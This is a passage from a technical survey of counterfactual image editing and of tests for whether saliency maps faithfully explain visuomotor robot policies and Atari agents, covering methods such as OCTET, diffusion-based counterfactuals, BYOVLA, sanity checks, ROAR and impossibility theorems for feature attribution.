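where M is the decision network, y the wanted decision, G the generator and z_c⁰ the original code for class c. A user can also restrict the search to certain classes and ask, for example, how the traffic lights would have to change. Because each class has one code, the method is poorly suited to recolouring one car and leaving the others alone.

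M is a classifier that labels a scene by whether the car can move forward or should stop or slow down. It doesn't drive the car, so its counterfactuals show what would change the label of a photograph, not a steering angle.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, object that a fixed layout rules out any finding about where objects are. Their generator builds a scene from 40 ellipses, or blobs, which it learned to associate with objects without any labels. Five numbers φ_k give the position, size, proportions and angle of blob k, and a vector ψ_k gives its appearance. The distance from the original is

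d = Σ_k ( ‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k⁰‖₁ ).

The search can move, restyle, add or remove objects, and the user can freeze either positions or appearances. In one scene, a classifier predicted that the car could go left, and the counterfactual moved the cars parked on the left closer. When Zemni and colleagues restricted the search to one yellow car, the counterfactual moved that car to the left, and when they restricted the search to the road, the counterfactual added a double line. This decision therefore has at least three counterfactuals, each suggesting a different reason for it.

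OCTET has to redraw a photograph from blobs before it can edit the scene. An encoder produces a first estimate, and an optimisation step then refines it until the redrawn scene resembles the photograph and produces similar activity inside the decision network. A small cue that the generator can't draw is lost at this stage, so it can never appear in a counterfactual. It is therefore fairer to compare the counterfactual with the redrawn scene than with the photograph, because its differences from the photograph include errors in the redrawing.

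Both papers measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A vision network converts a set of generated images and a set of real ones into vectors, and the FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets. Jacob and colleagues also provide code to count how many attributes an edit changes, which suits the face portraits they also tested on. Zemni and colleagues measure how close the edited image is to the original with LPIPS, which compares the two images through the internal features of a vision network, and they also report the success rate. Because FID describes a whole set, one impossible image among thousands barely affects it, so an engineer looking at a single counterfactual learns little about that image from a good FID.

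*SAFE* (2023) uses a saliency map to steer the generator towards the parts of a driving scene that the map marks as most influential. This should make the edits smaller, but the counterfactual can no longer serve as a check on the map, because the generator is less likely to change an important cue that the map misses.

### Editing by diffusion

More recent methods edit images with diffusion models, which produce more realistic images than the older generators. The procedure starts by mixing the original image x₀ with random noise ε,

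x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where a smaller α_t erases more of the original. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. At each step, a gradient from the network under study pushes the image towards the wanted output, and a second gradient pulls it back towards the original.

The network under study has never been trained on noisy images, so its gradients at the intermediate diffusion steps are unreliable. One early method estimates a clean image at every step and takes the gradient there, which Oueslati and colleagues report requires about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) use an estimate that takes less computation and work in a compressed image space. They also compare the network's gradient with the change the diffusion model predicts would fit the new label, and set the gradient to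 zero in every patch where the two directions differ by more than a chosen angle.

This filter removes much of the adversarial speckle, but it could also hide the faults an engineer most wants to find. For example, if the policy has learned to move the gripper right when a lamp is in view, the filter may remove the relevant gradient because a general image model is unlikely to link lamps to gripper commands.

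Farid and colleagues measure validity by the share of edited images that get the wanted label, and closeness by pixel distances, which they admit can reflect unimportant detail. For realism, they add a second version of the FID. An edited image keeps most of the content of a real photograph, so a method can get a better ordinary FID by changing the image less. The second version removes this advantage.

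Bender and colleagues argue that the field has paid too much attention to image quality. They would rather have an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals a classifier's reliance on the background than a beautiful one that doesn't. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and uses the copy's gradients to search for edits, so that small local irregularities have less influence. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its output. The method then blocks that change and searches again. If the first counterfactual removes a person's bow tie, the next one has to use something else, such as a hat.

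For the cup robot, the second search is more interesting because the first would probably produce a counterfactual that moves the cup, as everyone hopes. If the second search, with the cup locked in place, produced one that moves the lamp, it would show that the policy also relies on the lamp. Smoothing helps an engineer who wants to know how the policy behaves in general, but it may hide the cause if the gripper drifted because of a local irregularity.

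Oueslati and colleagues build a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model. This layer replaces the external classifier that guides other methods. When a user switches a concept on or off, the model makes a single pass and edits only the regions that its gradients mark as relevant. To explain an existing robot policy this way, someone would still have to run that policy on the edited image.

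All three methods explain image classifiers. To apply them to a visuomotor policy, we would have to replace the label with a target range of actions. This is easy with the gradient from the policy. It is harder with Farid and colleagues' filter and the concept layer, because both need the desired change described in words, and image models don't learn "gripper ten centimetres further right" as a category.

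### A cube added to a robot's table

In Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, a counterfactual image led to a change in a real scene. A PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to move its left hand from the left of a table to a red cube, going from one object to the next. A safety rule allowed each move only if the next object was closer than a threshold δ. In the failed run, the hand stopped because the gap before the red cube was too wide. Smith and Ramamoorthy wanted to find the smallest realistic change to the camera image that would let the hand reach the cube.

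The controller found objects with classical image processing, such as thresholds and edge detection, which provides no gradients. They therefore recorded the controller's results on many images and trained a convolutional network to imitate it. The network's output was 0 if the hand would reach the red cube, and otherwise the width of the gap where it would stop. They froze this stand-in and trained a generator to minimise

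L = 0.8 · L_g + 0.1 · L_c + 0.1 · L_p.

L_g is the distance between the original image and the edited one. L_c is the output of a discriminator that learns to tell edited images from real ones, and L_p measures how far the stand-in's output is from zero. Training alternated between the generator and the discriminator. Another network, trained on original images, then cleaned up the generator's output.

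In the edited image, a green cube stood in the gap between the red cube and a blue one. When Smith and Ramamoorthy placed a green cube there on the real table and ran the original controller, the hand reached the red cube. For other failed scenes, the generator put objects in other positions, in one case two at once. Smith and Ramamoorthy report that the controller succeeded with these too, but they don't report how many trials they ran.

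The experiment tests the whole chain from image to action. The edited image had produced the intended action in a neural network that stood in for the real controller, but the controller itself might have responded differently, and the clean-up step could have undone the edit. Success on the real table rules out both problems for these scenes. It is also a counterexample to the argument by Gjærum and colleagues that asking for an explanation someone can act on makes no sense in robotics, because nobody can change the robot's state at will. In this experiment, someone could change it by putting a cube on the table.

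The result is more limited as evidence about learned policies. Smith and Ramamoorthy knew the rule in advance and could have predicted from it that a cube in the gap would help. Knowing the right answer makes the task a good test of the generator, but the result doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown cue in a network trained from demonstrations. A cube placed outside the gap would have been a useful control.

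The definition of closeness may also explain why the generator added a cube instead of moving the red one nearer. Moving an object changes the pixels where it was and where it goes, while adding one changes only one area. For a person at the table, the two changes take about the same effort.

Smith and Ramamoorthy also studied a learned controller for a simulated wheeled Husky robot on an oil platform. The controller uses an overhead image to predict the robot's position at each of the next five seconds. They asked the generator to change an image of a corridor blocked by a green barrier so that the controller would predict a straight path through it. The generator split the barrier in two, leaving a gap in the middle, and the predicted path moved closer to the straight line but didn't match it. They attribute the mismatch to the training data, which contained no scene with a barrier only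 on the right. The generator could draw only scenes like those it had been trained on, so it may have been unable to draw the image that would have brought the path closest to the straight line.

Smith and Ramamoorthy then compared three versions of this controller: one trained with cones and barriers, one with cones only, and one with no obstacles. All three were about equally sensitive to random noise in the image. Over ten scenes, the counterfactuals for the version trained with cones and barriers were closest to both the original image and the requested path, and those for the version trained with no obstacles were farthest from both. Smith and Ramamoorthy regard a small distance between the original image and the counterfactual as a sign of robustness, since a small change is enough to get the robot working again. Remman and Lekkas, describing the same study, associate robustness with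 a large distance.

Both interpretations can be right. A small distance to success is good if the controller initially fails, and a large distance to failure is good if it initially succeeds. Neither interpretation fits the third controller, which needed large edits because it had learned to ignore obstacles.

### Robots that don't use images

Remman and Lekkas studied a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by 180 distance readings from a laser scanner. A standard method that changed the readings one by one produced noise that no real room would cause. So they used a genetic algorithm to place virtual circles and rectangles around the robot, and computed the readings these shapes would produce. Every counterfactual is then a possible arrangement of objects, which guarantees realism more simply than any generator of camera images can.

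In one test, Remman and Lekkas asked what would make a robot reverse when it faced an empty floor with its goal straight ahead. All four counterfactuals they show put an obstacle in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box there, the robot began by reversing. They had set the weight on closeness to the original scene to zero, so the counterfactuals were not the smallest changes that would work.

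A second test was meant to cause a crash. The robot was reversing away from a large box in front of it, and the search was for an arrangement of obstacles that would make it drive forward. Oddly, the search found that adding more obstacles in front would do this. When a second box was added, the robot did start forward, as predicted. But the counterfactual predicted only the next action, and the robot then manoeuvred back and forth, turned right and drove round both boxes.

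Gjærum and colleagues approximate a controller with a decision tree that has a linear formula in each leaf. They use the tree to find a changed state, then run the original controller on it, so the reported action is always the one the controller would take in that state. Finding a counterfactual took an average of 0.21 seconds for a balancing pendulum and 0.036 seconds for a docking ship. Some of the pendulum's counterfactuals were physically impossible because the search changed only one coordinate of its free end, which can only move on a circle. Describing the pendulum by its angle solved the problem, but Gjærum and colleagues expect a similar fix to be much harder for the ship.

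If an edit moves a robot arm's gripper in the front camera view, the wrist camera view and the joint readings have to change to match. Otherwise the policy receives a combination of inputs that can't occur, and it may react to the mismatch rather than to the gripper's new position.

### When an edited image predicts what the robot will do

A generator learns from recorded scenes which features occur together. At the cup robot's desk, the lamp always stands beside the cup, so a generator trained on those recordings may move both whenever the search changes the position of one. The counterfactual for "ten centimetres further right" would then look the same for a policy that follows the cup and for one that follows the lamp. Oueslati and colleagues present preserving such correlations as an advantage, and it does make the images more realistic. But to find out which object steers the arm, the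 engineer needs an edit that moves one object without the other, even if the result looks less like the training data.

Separate control of each object helps, but the choice of distance still affects the answer. Let a policy shift its gripper by

g = 0.8c + 0.6l,

where c and l are the distances in centimetres by which the edit moves the cup and the lamp. The engineer asks for the smallest edit that gives g = 10.

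| Rule for the smallest edit | Cup moves | Lamp moves |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares, c² + l² | 8 cm | 6 cm |
| Smallest sum of distances, \|c\| + \|l\| | 12.5 cm | 0 cm |
| Cup locked in place | 0 cm | 16.7 cm |

Jacob and colleagues use squared distances and Zemni and colleagues use absolute ones, both measured between codes rather than in centimetres. Absolute distances give simpler counterfactuals, in which fewer objects change. In this example, the simpler counterfactual leaves the lamp unchanged, although the lamp has three quarters as much influence as the cup. So one counterfactual that leaves an object unchanged doesn't show that the object has no effect on the policy. Agreement among many counterfactuals is more informative. When Remman and Lekkas asked why their robot turned left around a box, all 100 counterfactuals for a right turn put an obstacle on the left.

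If only one frame is edited, a policy that carries out 15 actions per image will act on the edited frame for all 15, then receive an unedited image. A lamp shifted ten centimetres to the right in that frame would appear to jump there and back, which could not happen on a real desk. To learn what the policy would do with the lamp in its new place, the engineer has to apply the edit consistently to every frame or move the real lamp.

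A useful control is to pass the original image through the generator without asking for any change. If this alone shifts the gripper command by four centimetres, a five-centimetre shift when the generator also changes the lamp is poor evidence that the lamp affected the command.

### Edited images in tests on robots

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses edited images to forecast where a policy will fail. The method starts from conditions the user cares about, such as different lighting, rather than searching for the smallest change that alters an action. It edits images recorded in ordinary conditions to show the new ones, then tries to predict how the policy would perform there without running the robot in them.

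The forecast relies on an anomaly detector calibrated by conformal prediction. In the standard form of this technique, each of n ordinary observations gets a score for how unusual it is, and the alarm threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

A new ordinary observation then triggers a false alarm with probability at most ε. With 99 observations and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If edited images trigger the alarm much more often than 5% of the time, the policy would be seeing conditions unlike its usual ones and is more likely to perform worse.

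The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary images only. It doesn't cover missed failures or edited images, which may trigger the alarm because of traces left by the editing software. An unusual image doesn't necessarily cause a failure, since a robust policy may still work with a new tablecloth. These forecasts are useful for deciding which conditions to test first on the real robot. They can't show which object in the image the policy relies on, because a change of lighting alters the whole image at once.

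*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a method that edits images while the robot is working. It finds the regions of the current image that the policy is sensitive to, then uses automated editing tools to alter those that are irrelevant to the task, changing as little as possible. The policy then acts on the edited image. On real robots, distracting objects and backgrounds lowered success rates by up to 40%. With BYOVLA, the policies performed nearly as well as without the distractions.

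This is good evidence that nuisance regions affect whole runs and not only single predictions, because the objects stayed on the table and only the images changed. But the overall success rate doesn't show which of the edited regions had caused the failures. Finding out would require separate runs with one region edited at a time.

BYOVLA also depends on a judgement about what is irrelevant. Painting out a new lamp that confuses the cup robot should help. But if the policy learned to find the cup by a lamp that was there in every demonstration, painting out that lamp might make the robot miss a cup it would otherwise have picked up.

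## How can a saliency map be tested for faithfulness?

Researchers test a saliency map indirectly, because no one has a correct map for a trained policy to compare it with. They change the network and see whether the map changes too, or they hide the regions the map ranks highest and see whether the policy performs worse. These tests detect different faults, so a map can pass one and fail the other.

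### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the maps before and after. If the cup robot's map looks the same after its policy's weights are randomized, the map can't be showing what the policy learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised one block of layers after another, from the output back to the image, which took 17 steps for the largest network. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the network was random. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ranking of pixels by signed score lost its resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. Both methods multiply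 a gradient by the image or by its difference from a reference, so the shapes in the photograph remain visible even when the gradient is noise.

A second check used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can fit only by memorising the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, even though the labels were unrelated to the digits' shapes.

A method that fails a check can't help with debugging or any other task that depends on what the network learned. VisualBackProp would fail the first check at once, because it ignores the layers that compute the steering angle. Passing proves much less, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a pattern of random dots would pass, since new weights would produce an entirely new pattern. Adebayo and colleagues therefore offer the checks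 as a way to rule methods out.

Even a failed test should be interpreted with care, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. When a photograph contains one object, that object has most of the edges and most of the information about the label, so a random network and a trained one can produce similar maps for different reasons. The study therefore combined two objects in each image and trained separate networks to label one or the other. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, which is consistent with the earlier Seaquest example, where its maps helped researchers find a programming mistake.

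An engineer could do the same with the cup robot by training one policy to reach for the cup and another to reach for the lamp, in scenes where the positions of the two objects vary. If a saliency method gives both policies the same map, the engineer can't use it to tell them apart.

A related approach is to test localisation. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, found that maps based on the similarity between words and image patches are fragile and often misleading, and they built a benchmark that scores how well a vision-language model's maps locate the relevant patch. A localisation score measures faithfulness only if the model has to use that patch to get the answer. For example, if the model can infer a cup's position from a lamp on the same desk, a faithful map may highlight the lamp and miss the cup.

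### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, left the network's behaviour alone and changed only how it represents its input. A neuron in the first layer computes z = w · x + b. Suppose we add the same constant image m to every input and replace the bias b with b − w · m. Then

z = w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b,

so every later layer receives the same numbers as before. The two networks give the same output for every image, and their gradients are the same too. The researchers built such a pair for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0.

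Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave both networks identical maps. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies by the shifted pixel values directly. Integrated gradients gave the networks different maps when the reference was an image of zeros, but not when it was an image filled with the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifts with the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues then used a chequered pattern as the constant image. The maps now differed with the second reference too, and the pattern appeared in them although it had no effect on any output.

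Guided backpropagation passes this test and fails the original weight test, so neither can replace the other.

The same problem affects a robot's joint readings. Suppose a policy's output is 2x and a joint reads x = 3, so gradient times input gives the joint a score of 6. A technician then recalibrates the sensor so that the same pose reads 0, and adds 6 to the policy's bias to compensate. The robot moves as before, but the joint's score is now 0. Agrawal and colleagues score the robot's state with gradient times input in GRAF-VLA, so their ranking of the joints depends partly on where each sensor's zero is set.

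These methods measure importance relative to a reference, so changing the reference can reasonably change the answer if someone chose it for its meaning, such as the arm's resting position. Usually, though, the reference is zero only because that is the software's convention.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Masking and insertion both test whether the regions a map ranks highest affect behaviour more than the others, which neither of the earlier checks does. Masking tests hide the top-ranked regions, while insertion tests start with everything hidden and uncover the top-ranked regions first.

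*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that hide parts of the screen. Three appeared earlier: the blurred spots of Greydanus and colleagues, the random masks of RISE, and SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen move. The fourth, Occlusion Sensitivity, slides a black square over the screen. The fifth, LIME, divides the screen into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The researchers used 1,000 frames from each of the four games the agents played, which were Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout.

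The first test was to scramble the agents' weights layer by layer. Most of the maps changed as they should, but randomising the output layer had little effect on the blurred-spot maps. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the score counted only the change in the chosen move, instead of adding up the changes in all the moves, so the fault lay in the score rather than the blur. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because the method reuses the same segments for every version of the agent.

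For the insertion test, the researchers uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, and recorded the agent's output for the move it had originally chosen. A good ranking makes the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. These agents output a Q-value for each move, which combines the value of the situation with the move's advantage over the others. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, covering the screen once with black and once with random noise. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man.

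| Output measured, and cover | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding what mattered for the value of the situation, and SARFA was best at finding what mattered for the choice of move. For example, the other methods regularly highlighted the score display, which is a strong indicator of how the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. SARFA also had the best advantage score in Space Invaders and Frostbite. Breakout was an exception, with LIME doing best on most measures.

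Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA both did worse than a random map in Pac-Man when the test used noise as the cover. Huber and colleagues traced this to the colour used to make the maps. When they made the occlusion maps with grey squares, the Q-value score under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98. When SARFA used a blur, its advantage score under noise rose from −0.74 to 1.12. But with these changes, both methods fell to about the level of a random map when the cover was black.

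The agents were the same throughout, so these maps show what matters under a particular kind of damage to the image. That can still be useful when the damage has a clear meaning. Painting a ghost black removes it from a black background, and an engineer may want to know what happens when the ghost isn't there. Noise is harder to interpret because a screen full of it resembles no situation in the game. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map had a better advantage score under noise than the original version of every method, which suggests that this version of the test hardly measured the quality of the rankings.

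The researchers had also searched 4,918 combinations of settings, on a small sample of frames, for those that did best on the insertion test. The benchmark therefore shows how well each method can do when tuned for this test, and the default settings may produce worse maps.

### Ranking patches for a robot arm

Agrawal and colleagues applied masking and insertion to Evo-1, the small VLA that GRAF-VLA explains. For each new image the robot took, they ranked the patches again, hid or kept a fixed share, and let the robot act on the result. They compared GRAF-VLA with random selection and with rankings by average attention in either the shallow layers or all layers. The table gives success rates in percent. A better ranking gives a lower rate when patches are hidden and a higher rate when they are kept.

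| Benchmark and test | Random | Attention, shallow layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide top 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, keep only top 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, hide top 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, hide top 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, keep only top 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, keep only top 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

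GRAF-VLA clearly wins on Meta-World. Each rate there comes from 500 runs, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 17-point gap. The random patches are an essential control because they show that the loss depends on which patches are missing, not only how many.

On Meta-World, attention averaged over all layers did much better than random patches in the hiding test, but worse than random when only the top 30% of patches remained. Hiding one thing the robot can't do without, such as the gripper, is enough to make it fail, but the robot keeps working only if everything it needs stays visible. A map that finds the gripper but misses the cup can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

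On LIBERO, shallow attention does better when the share of hidden or kept patches is small, and GRAF-VLA does better when the kept share is large. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the second camera may compensate for missing patches, but this explains attention's advantage only if attention spreads its top patches better across both views. The bright corner spots in GRAF-VLA's maps may also displace more useful patches from the top 10%.

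Tuning may have contributed too. The researchers chose GRAF-VLA's settings for LIBERO using two tests, one that hid the top 50% of patches and one that kept only those patches. In the hiding test, every method except random selection leaves a success rate of 1% to 2%, so this test could hardly distinguish one good setting from another.

In the single-step test, which only records how far missing patches would have changed the predicted actions, attention did slightly better under masking on Meta-World. On LIBERO, attention was ahead by 4.4% under masking and 6.9% under insertion when the results for all shares of patches were combined.

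These distances differ from success rates for several reasons. Most of the distance may come from planned movements that the robot never makes, because it takes a new image before reaching them. An average over the whole run also gives the grasp no more weight than the approach, when a small error does no harm. A larger distance doesn't always mean that the policy has lost more information. On LIBERO, hiding the 80% of patches that GRAF-VLA ranked highest changed the actions by 6.74, but hiding every patch changed them by 6.49.

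Which test is better depends on what someone wants to know. An investigator who asks why the arm made a particular movement needs the single-step result, preferably for the actions the robot carried out. Someone deciding whether to approve the robot needs the closed-loop result. The two tests can produce different rankings, so if a paper reports only one, the method that ranks first may depend on which test was chosen.

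### Judging a map by the changes that made it

Zhang and colleagues tested ISS, their version of random masks, in another way. In 1,000 episodes, they altered only nuisance regions, such as the background, by changing the texture, warping the shapes, or blurring random blocks. For each episode, they measured how much the action and the map each changed. They reasoned that a faithful map should change more when the action changes more. They compared ISS with attention and with token norm, which scores each patch by the length of its vector.

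| Method | Correlations under the three kinds of change |
|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

ISS has the highest correlation each time, but the comparison favours it. Every ISS score measures how far masking moves the action from the one for the whole image. If a new texture on the wall changes that original action, every term in the map changes with it. The blurred blocks are also generated the same way as the ISS masks, with the same grid and settings. The attention map is a weak baseline because it comes from the last layer of the image encoder, so it can't reflect anything that happens later in the network, including when the policy combines the image with the instruction and computes an action.

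Any test of faithfulness has to measure changes in the action, because a policy depends on something in the image only if changing it changes the action. But the test is less informative when it repeats the operation that produced the map. Good agreement then shows that the researchers used enough masks to get a stable result, but not that the map predicts the effect of a different change. Huber and colleagues left masking tests out of their benchmark for this reason, since all five methods made their maps by hiding regions. A more independent test of ISS would replace or move an object that the map ranks highly and record what the robot does.

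The correlations also don't test whether the map highlights the right place. Zhang and colleagues measure how much a map changes by the cosine similarity between its two versions, which multiplies matching pixels and adds up the results. Mirroring every map from left to right wouldn't change these similarities or the three correlations of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, even though the cup's importance would then appear on the opposite side of the desk.

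A second experiment added noise to the nuisance regions and measured how stable the maps stayed. ISS maps had an average similarity of 0.995, attention maps 0.959 and token-norm maps 0.999. The researchers rank ISS first because they also count the change in the action, which they give as 0.002 for ISS and attention but 0.011 for token norm. This difference is puzzling, because the action comes from the policy and shouldn't depend on which map someone draws afterwards. If all three methods used the same episodes and the same noise, the action changes should match, and token norm would then be the most stable. A map that ignores the policy can also be perfectly stable, so stability alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

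### Retraining on masked images

Masking tests also measure how the network reacts to an unfamiliar image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs was right only 0.5% of the time on the masked ones. A new classifier trained on photographs masked this way was right 63.53% of the time, so the masked photographs still contained most of the information, which the first classifier couldn't use.

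ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images and measures its accuracy. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than random rankings, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help, but a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

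Retraining creates other problems. The positions of the missing pixels are a new cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For a robot, this cue could be enough to do the task. If the map covers the cup exactly, the grey patch has the cup's shape and position, and the new policy can learn to grasp the patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that a blurry map removes whole areas, while a finely speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to infer the missing ones. The squared variant that did so well in ROAR also tended to remove whole objects.

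More seriously, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the robot follows the lamp, and a faithful map highlights the lamp. After the lamp is removed from every image, a retrained policy learns to find the cup and succeeds. ROAR would then score the faithful map poorly. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not drop until every redundant cue has gone, so they remove increasing shares of pixels.

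Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar difficulty. Only four of its 16 features carried signal, but all 16 shared a source of noise. The researchers built the worst possible ranking by placing the 12 features without signal at the top, then removed features in that order. A linear model that was not retrained quickly lost accuracy, while a retrained one lost none until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. But a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 features, because subtracting them cancels some of the shared noise, so the original model did rely on them. ROAR correctly shows which features a model needs to do the task, but these can differ from the features this model uses.

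Retraining also takes much more computation for policies. The original study created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 in about two hours on one graphics card, so testing one explanation method at five levels of pixel removal, with five repetitions each, would take about 50 hours, not including the time to compute the maps. At 5.18 seconds per ISS map, computing maps for a million training frames would take 60 days. Each new policy would then need hundreds of closed-loop runs, with the old policy running alongside to compute the masks. Fine-tuning is also only a partial substitute for retraining from scratch, since the pretrained network has already learned from intact images.

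Most robot studies therefore skip retraining and rely on controls. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, also masked the same number of patches at random. This helps because both conditions make the image unfamiliar, but a single large hole over the cup may still disturb the network differently from scattered patches.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some saliency methods can't be used to reliably answer certain questions. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image being explained and its average output for a set of reference images. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature gets the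 score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory.

A feature can score zero even when the policy responds to it. Suppose the gripper's sideways shift in centimetres can depend only on the lamp's brightness b, which is 1 now and 0 in the reference image. Policy A always shifts the gripper by 2. Policy B shifts it by |4b − 2|, which falls from 2 at b = 0 to 0 at b = 0.5 and returns to 2 at b = 1. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the current output minus the output for the reference, which is 2 − 2 = 0 for both policies. But dimming the lamp by a tenth changes policy B's shift by 0.4 centimetres and doesn't change policy A's.

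The general theorem says that this can happen for any feature and any score. Suppose an engineer uses the score to sort policies into those that respond to small changes in the lamp and those that don't. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising a policy that responds, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing one that doesn't. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

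Someone who tosses a coin and never looks at the map gets 0.5 for both, which is already the best trade-off the theorem allows.

This is a worst-case result about all the policies that a flexible network could represent, so the scores could still be useful for the policies that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. On the three image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were no better. Those experiments tested the methods on single pixels in small images, so they don't show how well the methods identify a whole object such as a lamp.

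The theorems also don't cover methods that lack the two properties, such as attention maps, Grad-CAM or ISS, but those methods can still be wrong. Plain gradients do correctly show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. In the example, the gradient is 0 for policy A and 4 for policy B.

Nor do the theorems rule out running the policy on changed images. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output never changes by more than L per unit of change in the feature, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

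1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

and will never raise a false alarm. Suppose the gripper's command shifts by at most 1 centimetre for each centimetre the lamp moves, and the engineer wants to detect a shift of 1 centimetre when the lamp moves up to 20. Then 2ε / Lδ is 0.1, and 22 edited images give a 90% chance of detecting it. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for π0.5, this takes less than two seconds of computing.

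The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. The researchers' example with ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs, so it is better to test one movement of one object. The limit L is harder to guarantee, because OpenVLA's commands jump from one bin to the next, and a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may switch abruptly between the two. All 22 trials could then miss an effect that occurs only in a narrow range of lamp positions.

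## Do explanations drawn from saliency maps survive when the scene is changed?

A faithful saliency map shows which parts of the image affect the action, and viewers usually go on to infer why. If the map highlights the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the obvious explanation is that the agent has noticed and is avoiding them. This explanation implies how the agent would act if the ghosts were somewhere else, so a researcher can test it by moving them. Atrey and colleagues collected such explanations from published work on game agents, then tested three of their own by changing the game.

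### Forty-six claims

A survey of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map (based on gradients, blurring parts of the image, hiding objects, or attention) found 11 that used the maps to make claims about an agent. These papers made 46 such claims, and in every one they treated the bright area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had an additional experiment to support them.

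Seventeen of the 46 claims come from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, by Yang, Bai, Zhang and Torr (2018), so the totals partly reflect one group's habits. Even among the other 29, only three were tested.

All three tested claims alleged a weakness in the agent. One group suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air, ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. They also turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left. More flattering claims, such as that a Space Invaders agent had a "sophisticated aiming strategy", were not tested in this way.

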